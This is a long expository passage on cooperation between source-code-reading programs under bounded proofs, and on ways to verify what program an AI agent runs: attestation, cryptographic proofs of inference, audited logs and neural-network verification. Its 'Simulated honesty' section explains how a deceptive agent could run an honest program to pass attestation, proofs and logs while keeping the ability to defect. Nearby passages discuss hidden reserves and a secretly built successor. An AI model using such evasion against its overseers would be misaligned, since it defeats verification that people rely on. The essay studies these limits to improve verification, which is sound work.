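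A related program, DIMCID, tries to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. In an example that they marked as easy, Critch and colleagues claimed that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong when the budget is large:

1. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "I cooperate" is false, so the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true, and a slightly longer proof establishes it.
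2. DIMCID finds this longer proof and defects. So a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect.
3. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists, and DIMCID defects whatever its opponent does.

DIMCID acts on a spurious proof, like the agent that takes $5 instead of $10. CIMCIC avoids this fault because a proof that it defects would make it cooperate. The correction also settles what DupocBot does against DIMCID, which Critch and colleagues had left open. DupocBot defects, because no sound system can prove that DIMCID cooperates.

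### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They rejected the natural argument for this, which is that the programs are mirror images and so must do opposite things, and that DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. The argument fails, they said, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's text doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the system represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof about one action might be slightly longer than the matching proof about the other, and a difference of a few characters can determine whether a proof fits within the length limit.

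Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a proof system, S, that treats the actions alike. S is PA with an extra symbol for each action and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. S also includes the same axiom with the symbols exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

Sentences in S refer to programs by number, and exchanging the action symbols in a sentence would not change an ordinary numeral. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with an expression that contains the action symbols, so that exchanging the symbols turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

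1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two action symbols throughout. Every axiom becomes an axiom and every step remains valid, so the result is a proof of the same length.
2. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Exchanging the symbols turns one search into the other, so either both succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible, because DupocBot is unexploitable.
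4. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

The result holds for every length limit, however small, because the argument doesn't require estimating the length of a proof. It settles the open question for S. A designer whose proof system treats the actions differently can't rely on this result, but she could switch to S.

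### Certifying that a search has failed

In step 4, each program acts on the failure of its own search. Other matches are harder to settle because one program has to prove that another's search fails. A search checks a finite number of texts, so if it fails, S can prove that it does, but the proof may be longer than the limit on the search.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof in S, of length at most k, that it defects. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If S had a proof of length at most k that the program defects because its search fails, the search would have found it. Any proof that derives the program's action from the failed search must therefore be longer than k.

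The same difficulty affects matches between less contrived programs. DBot runs its opponent against an unconditional defector and does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot defects against the defector, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of length k or less that DBot cooperates. Such a proof must show that DupocBot's own search, also limited to length k, fails against the defector.

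Such a proof would also show that S is consistent up to about length k. If S had a proof of a contradiction well within the budget, it could prove anything in a few more steps, including that the defector cooperates, and DupocBot's search would succeed. DupocBot's choice therefore depends on the length of S's shortest proof that no contradiction in S has a proof of at most n symbols. For each n, S can prove this by a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than zero, which does not rule out a proof short enough for DupocBot to find. Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether a proof of about n symbols exists the bounded consistency problem, and they know of no result on it.

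They worked out every match among eight programs. Besides DBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and the two unconditional programs, these are:

- TitForTatBot, which does whatever its opponent does against an unconditional cooperator.
- OBot, which cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector.
- EBot, which defects if its opponent cooperates with an unconditional defector. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with either an unconditional cooperator or a program that mirrors its opponent's action.

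The table gives the action of the program on the left when all budgets are large and equal (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **Unconditional defector** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
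| **TitForTatBot** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| **DBot** | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **OBot** | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **EBot** | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **DupocBot** | C | D | C | D* | D | D* | C | D |
| **CupodBot** | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

The asterisks mark the two of the 36 matches whose outcomes depend on the bounded consistency problem. The table assumes that no proof of a search's failure fits within the budget. If such proofs fit, DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot. DBot and EBot cooperate with DupocBot in either case. Duclaux and colleagues treat the assumption as a convention and leave both possibilities open in their theorems.

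A PrudentBot with a budget depends on it much more heavily. Its second check is on how the opponent treats an unconditional defector. If the opponent is a program like DupocBot, this check requires a proof that a search fails. If no such proof fits the budget, PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested, including a copy of itself. If the proofs fit, it cooperates with DupocBot, EBot, CIMCIC and its copy.

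The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1 for its second check, but Duclaux and colleagues have every program search for proofs in S. Adding an axiom for the second check only, stating that S is consistent, would presumably restore cooperation with DupocBot, because there would then be a short proof that DupocBot's search fails.

CIMCIC's match with CupodBot is also unsettled. CIMCIC takes the same actions as DupocBot against all eight programs under the table's convention, but it is not CupodBot's mirror image, so the argument from exchanging the actions doesn't apply.

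### Checking the outcomes by machine

Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in the proof assistant Lean. The result has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. They designed the definitions and main statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. Lean checks the agents' proofs, but readers still have to check that the ten basic definitions describe the intended game.

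About 96,000 of the lines prove that S can verify its own proofs within a limited length. Critch and colleagues had assumed this, with a verification at most a constant times as long as the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much looser limit, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the bounded theorem only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k. For a larger set of twelve programs, the Lean code settles 69 of the 78 possible matches and shows how the other nine depend on the bounded consistency problem.

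### Which programs survive

The table of outcomes also determines which programs players would choose. Duclaux and colleagues let each player pick one of the eight programs at random, with any probabilities, and computed all the equilibria. There are 21 extreme equilibria, which fall into three groups, and all the others are mixtures of these.

| Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
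|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 2 |
| 1 | 11/18, or about 61% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and it is the only program that appears in all of them. In one equilibrium, each player chooses an unconditional cooperator with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. A player who switched to an unconditional defector would get 3 from the cooperator and 0 from DupocBot, an average of 2, the same as from cooperating. If the probability of the unconditional cooperator were any higher, the defector would do better.

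Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations to see which equilibrium a population might reach. Each started with random shares of the eight programs. Programs met at random, and those with above-average payoffs became more common. All the populations reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, and in 955 it coexisted with both unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBots.

The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. This gives unconditional defectors an advantage over DupocBot, because they get 3 against that troll and DupocBot gets 0. With both trolls present, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

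If proofs of failure do fit within the length limit, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear among the original eight programs, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends. DupocBot can spread among defectors, but it spreads very slowly while it is rare because it gains only when it meets another DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues describe the fully cooperative group as unchanged in this case, but the payoffs imply that some of its mixtures are no longer equilibria. Against the mixture of two thirds unconditional cooperators and one third DupocBots, DBot would now get 3 from the cooperators and 2 from DupocBot. Its average would be about 2.67, so a player would gain by switching to it. Two players who both choose DupocBot are still in equilibrium, because no program can exploit DupocBot.

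The simulations also deduct nothing from an agent's payoff for searching, although Critch and colleagues had suggested that studies of such populations might do so. Even a small deduction would give unconditional cooperators an advantage over DupocBots in a fully cooperative population. The unconditional cooperators would spread until they made up more than two thirds of the population, and defecting would then be advantageous again.

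## Showing that the published program is the one that runs

Results about program games assume that the programs the players read are the programs that play. Outside the game, nobody guarantees this. A designer can publish DupocBot's source code but run an unconditional defector. A genuine DupocBot with a large budget will read the published code, correctly prove that the published program cooperates, and cooperate. It then gets −1 because its actual opponent defects.

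What a machine is running is a physical fact, so the other party has to learn it from evidence. Suppose again that the stranded hitchhiker is a machine, and that its designers have proved that its program pays the driver $1,000 once it reaches town. The driver still needs answers to four questions:

- Is the program that the proof describes the one on this machine?
- Is it running now?
- Is nothing else acting for the same party, such as a second program that can also spend the money?
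- Will it still be running when the promise falls due?

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for computers that accept programs from strangers. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must never write outside its own memory. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's computer works out from the program's text what the proof has to establish, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the check succeeds. The receiver has to trust the checker, the policy and the description of how the processor behaves, but doesn't have to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

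The method works because the receiver runs the program herself, so she knows it is the program she checked, and she decides how long it runs. The driver can't do this, because her passenger runs its own program. She could offer to run the payment routine on her phone, but the passenger would then have to trust her phone with its money.

It doesn't matter which program is running if the user can check its output. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes "proof-carrying output", where an AI system returns each answer with a proof that a machine can check. The user can check a theorem or a timetable this way on delivery. A promise to pay is different, because the user can't check that it has been kept until the payment is due.

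### Hardware attestation

Attestation is evidence, usually signed by hardware, of which program a machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA's AI chips. When the software starts, the processor computes a measurement of it and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the software does. The NVIDIA chip issues a similar report about itself.

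The driver compares the measurement with the hash of the program she has read. If she also sends a random number and the signed report includes it, she knows the report is new. If the measurement and the hash match, she then knows that the right program is on the machine and was running a moment ago.

The measurement covers only what the machine loaded at launch. A program that takes instructions from a file can later behave very differently without any change in its measurement, so the proof about the program has to cover every input it might receive. The report also doesn't cover the owner's other machines.

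Attestation adds little overhead. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same computer with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering requests, and training lost 10–13%. Standard software with unsuitable settings lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, took the hardware's security for granted, and did not measure the overhead of the attestation step. Other measurements are broadly similar. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100 chips, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its attestation layer added no overhead beyond that of the protected mode. The slowdown is much larger if a machine keeps swapping models in and out of memory, because it must encrypt and decrypt each one. In that setting, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues,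 2025) found that an unprotected H100 did 45–70% more work than a protected one.

The weak point is the hardware, because the driver has to trust that the manufacturer kept its signing key secret and that the chip has no exploitable flaw. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) notes that hardware flaws are an obvious target for attackers and extremely hard to fix afterwards. The passenger's owner also has physical possession of the chip. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that hardware will need physical monitoring for the foreseeable future. He also doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. These problems matter more when the stakes are higher, since few people would take a chip apart to avoid a $1,000 fare, but a government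 might do so to escape a treaty.

### Cryptographic proofs of an output

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The commitment is a fingerprint that the provider can't later match to different weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, states what the proof then establishes as

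y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the output, W the committed weights, x the prompt, r a random seed that the provider didn't choose, and F an exact rule for running the model. The prover turns the whole computation into equations between whole numbers, and the verifier checks them at random points. If any equation is false, the check almost certainly fails. The verifier needs neither the weights nor an AI chip.

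These proofs have recently become much faster. The table's first two figures come from *DiFR* (2025), the third from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), and the fourth from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word, and a forward pass is one run of the network.

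| System | Model and number of parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds per forward pass |
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

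*DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. The estimate assumes a separate forward pass for each token. Once the reply exists, a prover can cover all the tokens in a single pass, as Sable does, so the estimate was too high even for the older systems.

Proving an answer still takes far more computing time than producing it. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as much computing time as running the model on his own system. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside collaborators, needs about 72 to 94 times the chip time of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The two ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, which would be a heavy surcharge on every chatbot reply but is trivial next to a $1,000 promise.

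The proofs have other limits besides cost:

- The customer needs a trustworthy commitment. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, points out that a customer who gets it only from the provider has no independent evidence of which model it belongs to. With open weights, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment. With secret weights, the party that computes it is the one the customer distrusts.
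- The proof is about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In FlashProve's tests, none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched this version's top choice at every token. The provider therefore has to serve the version it can prove.
- Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but handle at most 1,024 tokens of text.

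FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean, but people will normally check proofs with a faster C++ program, so FlashProve also has a version of the problem it is meant to solve. Although the Lean and C++ verifiers agreed on every test, the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought it was already feasible to prove which version of a model is running. They wanted such proofs so that auditors could tell whether the model in use is the one that outside testers evaluated. The driver would learn less, because the proof would show only that the committed model wrote "I will pay you $1,000", not that the model will still control the money in town. The provider could also run any number of other models at the same time.

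Checking only part of a computation is much faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to every intermediate value in the network, then reveals only those along a randomly chosen path. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. But checking a single path can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

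### Logs open to audit

Auditors can apply the same idea to everything a machine does. In Cankaya's design, simple devices on the network cables record the traffic to and from the owner's servers. The owner keeps the records, and the verifier receives only signed hashes of them. The owner can't change a record without changing its hash. Later, the verifier picks records at random, and the owner has to feed the originals into a sealed facility, which reruns the work and reports only what both sides agreed to disclose. Both sides have to trust the guards, the wiring and the inspections, but not each other's chips, because different chips repeat the calculations and the parties compare the results.

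If the verifier checks a random fraction s of the records, her chance of catching at least one of n false ones is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is 1%, she has a 95% chance of catching someone who falsifies 300 records, but only a 1% chance of catching someone who falsifies one. Random checks therefore work best against a party that has to cheat many times.

The owner must also have something to lose. Cankaya borrows a rule from work on "covert adversaries", who cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. They are deterred if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. At a 1% chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $100,000 to deter someone from cheating for $1,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that better AI auditors could reread old logs, so a cheater could later be caught by methods that don't exist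 yet. But an audit with a penalty is another way of changing the payoffs, and it doesn't help a driver who will never see her passenger again.

A mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya notes that a random hardware error can also change a hash, and that a cheater could falsely blame such an error. Reruns of neural networks can also differ without any cheating, because rounding depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine handled at once. The log has to include those details for the auditor to get exactly the same result.

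Showing that the log is complete is also difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates for each declared job on a group of AI chips. It treats proving that there were no undeclared jobs as a separate task, because chips that have been tampered with could exchange data without logging it. Measuring the chips' power draw might reveal hidden work, but *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) found that such a monitor can stop detecting hidden training with no sign that it has failed.

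### Simulated honesty

A deceptive agent can run an honest program as one of its parts. The agent passes each question to this program and returns the program's answer, until the agent would lose too much by being honest. Because the honest program is running, it can pass attestation, produce valid cryptographic proofs and keep accurate logs, but none of this evidence shows that it controls what the agent does.

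One reply is that an altered program needs extra time to pass as the original. If the driver knows exactly how fast the passenger's processor is, she can set a task that the honest program can only just finish by a deadline. Pioneer and SWATT, two older schemes for checking software without special hardware, work this way. As *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* describes them, the program reads its own memory in an unpredictable order while the verifier times it. An altered program can give the right answers only by consulting a clean copy of the original, and the extra steps slow it down. If they add 5% to a ten-second task, the answer arrives half a second late. *SAGE* (2022) aims to bring software-based attestation to graphics processors, where it has to work across thousands of cores.

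A related approach is to use up the agent's spare computing capacity. Suppose its machine can do 100 units of work a second and the honest program needs 60. The verifier requires the machine to use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, which leaves no capacity to run a second program.

Both replies depend on an upper limit on what the agent can compute. An agent that has found a faster way to solve the puzzles, or that has another machine elsewhere, can meet the demands and still deceive. The honest program can't prove that no such machine exists. The limit is most believable when the agent runs on familiar chips in a guarded building with no outside connection, and least believable when the agent is a stranger in the desert who may have a radio. Even when the limit is believable, the verifier has to keep testing, because the agent can load a second program after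 passing a test.

The driver can avoid much of this problem if she cares only about the money. It doesn't matter what else the passenger is running if only the honest program can spend from its wallet.

### The wallet in town

Suppose the passenger's wallet is an account that anyone with a secret key can spend from. The honest program created the key inside a trusted execution environment, and the chip lets only a program with the same hash use it. The driver's check then has four steps:

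1. She reads the program and checks two proofs. One shows that it pays her $1,000 in town if it has agreed to. The other shows that it never reveals the key or passes it to an updated version of itself.
2. She sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report with the number, the program's hash and the wallet's address.
3. She checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program she read.
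4. She looks up the balance. If she has no signal in the desert, she can't do this, and she can't find out whether the manufacturer has withdrawn the signing key because of a flaw.

The driver now knows that the right program controls the money, and she drives to town. While she is driving, the passenger's owner replaces the program with one that doesn't pay. The new program has a different hash, so the chip won't let it use the key. The owner can't spend the money, but the driver doesn't get paid either. The same happens if he switches the machine off.

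Whether he pays therefore depends on how much is in the wallet. If it holds $5,000, paying leaves him with $4,000, while blocking the payment leaves all $5,000 out of reach. If it holds exactly $1,000, he gets nothing either way and has no reason to pay, so the driver should insist on a larger balance. The surplus then acts as a deposit, which makes paying worthwhile even for a causal decision theorist. Attestation and proof replace whoever would otherwise have to hold the deposit.

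The owner could also restart the honest program from a copy saved before it made the promise. The hash is correct, so the program can use the key, but it has no record of the agreement. He then tells it to send the money elsewhere. The theorem that the program pays if it has agreed is still true, because this copy never agreed to anything. To prevent this, the driver needs a record of the promise that the owner can't roll back.

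The simplest record would be a rule in the account that reserves $1,000 for her on arrival. She would then have an ordinary escrow and wouldn't need to know anything about the passenger's program. For a single payment, escrow is the better solution if someone trustworthy can run it. Verification is more useful when the promise covers how an agent will behave in situations that nobody can list in advance.

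### Building a successor together

For promises of that kind, Wei Dai proposed that two AIs build a new AI together. They first bargain until they agree on a joint decision procedure. Each then monitors the construction to make sure the new AI follows that procedure. Finally, both transfer all their resources to the new AI and shut down.

Slepnev asked for a model precise enough to program, without tricks that rely on comparing source code. Dai replied with a game that has a "joint secure construction service":

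1. Each player sends the service a text.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct text and uses the text as the machine's program.
3. Each player may transfer his resources to one of the machines, which then makes his moves for him.
4. The machines and any players who kept their resources play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the equilibrium Dai described, both players submit the same program and transfer their resources to the resulting machine. The program cooperates if both have done so and defects otherwise. As with two CliqueBots, neither player gains by deviating, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

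The model only partly meets Slepnev's request, because the service has to compare texts to decide how many machines to build. Comparing texts is less of a weakness here than for CliqueBot, since the players agree on the text before submitting it. The model's larger assumptions are that the service builds exactly what the players ask for and that everyone can see whether a transfer is complete.

Critics of the proposal say that these assumptions restate the original problem. Each agent still has to verify what program the new machine runs, and that the other agent has shut down without keeping a reserve or secretly building another successor that will defect. An agent that could deceive an auditor about its program could presumably also deceive one about its reserves.

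The objection is right about reserves, but joint construction does make the new machine easier to check. Both parties can watch it being assembled at a neutral site from the first component, whereas an auditor of an existing machine has to look for changes that its owner may have made years earlier. Watching isn't enough for advanced chips, which could have been tampered with in the supply chain. Cankaya regards proving that they weren't as an unsolved problem. The parties could adapt his method of repeating calculations on different hardware, with each supplying a processor and the machine acting only when both processors give the same result. Neither party could then change the machine's behaviour alone, which would also help to keep the agreed program in place. But either party could stop the machine by making its own processor give a different result. If the successor can rewrite itself,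 its builders would also need a reason to trust later versions.

How much a hidden reserve matters depends on what it can do. A party that secretly keeps a tenth of its resources may gain little if the successor controls everything else and can respond to an attack. But if a tenth is enough for one decisive strike, the other party needs to know that the transfer was complete before giving up its own resources. It must then again look for machines that it may not know exist.

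## Why proof fails for agents not built to be verified

Proving what an agent will do requires a program that someone can reason about. People have no source code to publish. A neural network has a program, but it consists mostly of millions or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to prove from them that the network will keep its promises. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so when it plays against a person or a neural network, it finds no proof and defects.

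| Unreadable opponent | Opponent gets | FairBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −1 | 3 |
| Cooperates if it expects cooperation | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |

If FairBot could have read the second opponent, both would have got 2. FairBot therefore misses a possible gain of 2, but it never gets −1. Among the opponents, being unreadable hurts only the honest ones. One that foresees FairBot's defection loses 2, and one that cooperates anyway loses 3. A defector loses nothing, because FairBot would have defected against it even if it were readable.

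A partner could cooperate with unreadable agents instead. Suppose a share h of them would return her cooperation and the rest would defect. She then gets 2h − (1 − h) on average, which is better than 0 when h is above one third. But h may fall, because an honest agent has a reason to make itself readable if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 2, while a defector has no reason to. As honest agents leave the unreadable group, those who remain look less trustworthy, including people who cannot become readable.

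### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem in 1953 that seems to make the whole project hopeless. Take any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. "Cooperates with every opponent" is such a property, and a short argument shows why nobody can decide it in general:

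1. Take any program M. Write a second program that measures the length n of its opponent's source code and runs M for n steps. It defects if M has stopped by then, and otherwise cooperates.
2. The second program always halts. It cooperates with every opponent if and only if M never stops.
3. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program cooperates with everyone could therefore tell whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every M.

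The theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right verdict on every program, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". FairBot works this way, and it defects when its search for a proof fails. The theorem also doesn't make any particular program hard to verify. A program that only returns "cooperate" can be proved to cooperate in a few lines, and a designer who wants others to trust her program can choose one with a short proof.

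Rice's theorem is a poor explanation of why it is hard to prove how a neural network will behave. A network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, and a computer stores its inputs with limited precision, so in principle someone could try every input. Proof is hard because there are far too many inputs to try, and because nobody chose the network for having a short proof of its behavior.

Nayebi's undecidability result about corrigibility has the same scope as Rice's theorem, because it concerns an algorithm that must judge every possible agent. He concludes that overseers must restrict the kinds of agent they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives and detecting misbehaviour. Building a verifiable agent is a way of restricting the kind of agent.

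His claim that checks over a limited number of steps are fast seems too strong, because they have to decide whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero. An agent could guess a random solution to a hard logic puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. To decide whether it can ever misbehave, the checker must find out whether the puzzle has a solution, and no known method does this quickly for all puzzles. A time limit makes the question decidable, but finding the answer may still take too long. The same kind of puzzle makes neural networks hard to verify.

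### What verifiers prove about neural networks

A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers of simple units. A common unit is the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier receives a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region, or to find an input that violates it.

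A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft. A typical question is whether a network gives acceptable advice throughout some range of those numbers.

Most leading verifiers compute bounds layer by layer and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 might output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds shows only that the output is at most 2. If the verifier splits the range at 0, one of the two units is 0 in each half, and it can prove that the output is at most 1. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could need as many as 2^300.

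Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would also be fast for a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A network can encode such a list, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

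- The clause above is false only if x₁ and x₂ are 0 and x₃ is 1. The unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) then returns 1, and for all other choices it returns 0. The network has one such unit per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum.
- For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The second output adds these up for all the variables.

The clauses have a solution if and only if some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so a verifier that determines whether such an input exists has solved the puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark of this kind with up to 100 variables, which tests verifiers on problems whose answers the organisers already know.

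NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and researchers can train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers trained this way. The one with the highest proven score classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its proven share fell to 60.3%. Across all six networks, about 5% of the checks timed out after 1,000 seconds.

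The field of neural network verification is growing, but the largest networks in its competition are not getting larger. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) count eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and comes from a benchmark made in 2022. Some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. Llama 4 Maverick, the language model that FlashProve handles, is nearly 3,000 times as large. FlashProve can handle a model of that size because it proves only what the model produced on one occasion, while a verifier has to cover a whole region of inputs.

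The tools also make mistakes. The winner in 2026 settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The tool in fourth place settled 2,637 and gave 94 such answers. Rounding can cause further errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which the running network does not use. A FairBot that relied on such a tool would no longer be guaranteed unexploitable, because that guarantee depends on soundness. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require the tools to produce checkable proofs.

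### Why "keeps its promises" is hard to state

Even a perfect verifier would need a formal statement of what to prove. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write "an aircraft is approaching from the left" as a range of numbers. Nobody knows how to write "the agent has promised to pay" that way, because people can make a promise in countless ways, and no simple set of ranges picks out the conversations that contain one.

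The safeNLP benchmark shows how far researchers have got with verifying networks that handle language. In one part, people ask a chatbot whether it is human. A large language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters decides whether the user is asking this. The researchers generate rewordings of a question, treat each one's list as a point, and find the smallest box that contains all the points. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box as this question.

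The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it assumes that the large model's translation into numbers is correct. It also covers only recognition. To prove that an agent keeps its promises, a verifier would have to connect a sentence in the desert to an action in town several hours later, after the agent has read any amount of other text.

### Proofs about one prompt

Researchers can prove something about much larger models if they fix the prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a language model's reply has a given property. For any unfinished reply, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished reply, and a separate program checks the finished ones. Suppose the finished replies that amount to "pay" have a total probability of 70%,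 and those that amount to "refuse" have 20%. The remaining 10% belongs to unfinished replies, so the model pays with a probability between 70% and 80%. The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters each had at least a 90% chance of giving an acceptable reply to a prompt, with replies limited to 32 tokens. Checking each prompt took about two minutes. In the tests on toxic language and insecure code, between 18 and 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model and the test. Longer replies are harder to check because the number of possible continuations grows so fast.

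This is promising for a strict predictor, since the forecast in Newcomb's problem concerns one choice in one situation. If the predictor knows the model's weights and the exact prompt, and the answer is short, she may be able to prove that the model is very likely to one-box. The hitchhiker's driver is worse off because the prompt in town will include everything her passenger has seen on the way, which she can't know in advance. Wadhwa and colleagues deal with many prompts by sampling them, so they can make only statistical claims about the whole set.

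If the passenger is a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, she might try to read that instead. In BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues also looked at cases where a reasoning model had drafted secure code in its notes, and calculated the chance that its final answer would be insecure. That chance was above 10% in 22% of the cases for one model and 49% for another. Written reasoning can therefore give some idea of what a model will do, but it doesn't commit the model to doing it.

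### People who can be read a little

Humans face the same problem with each other. In Yudkowsky's version of the hitchhiker story, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied fleeting facial expressions. Ekman asks the hitchhiker whether he has really thought through what he will do in town, and watches his face as he answers. Yudkowsky points out that the problem matters even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. With a fare of $1,000 and a life worth $1,000,000, as before, passengers who would pay do better on average once the driver's accuracy is above 50.025%.

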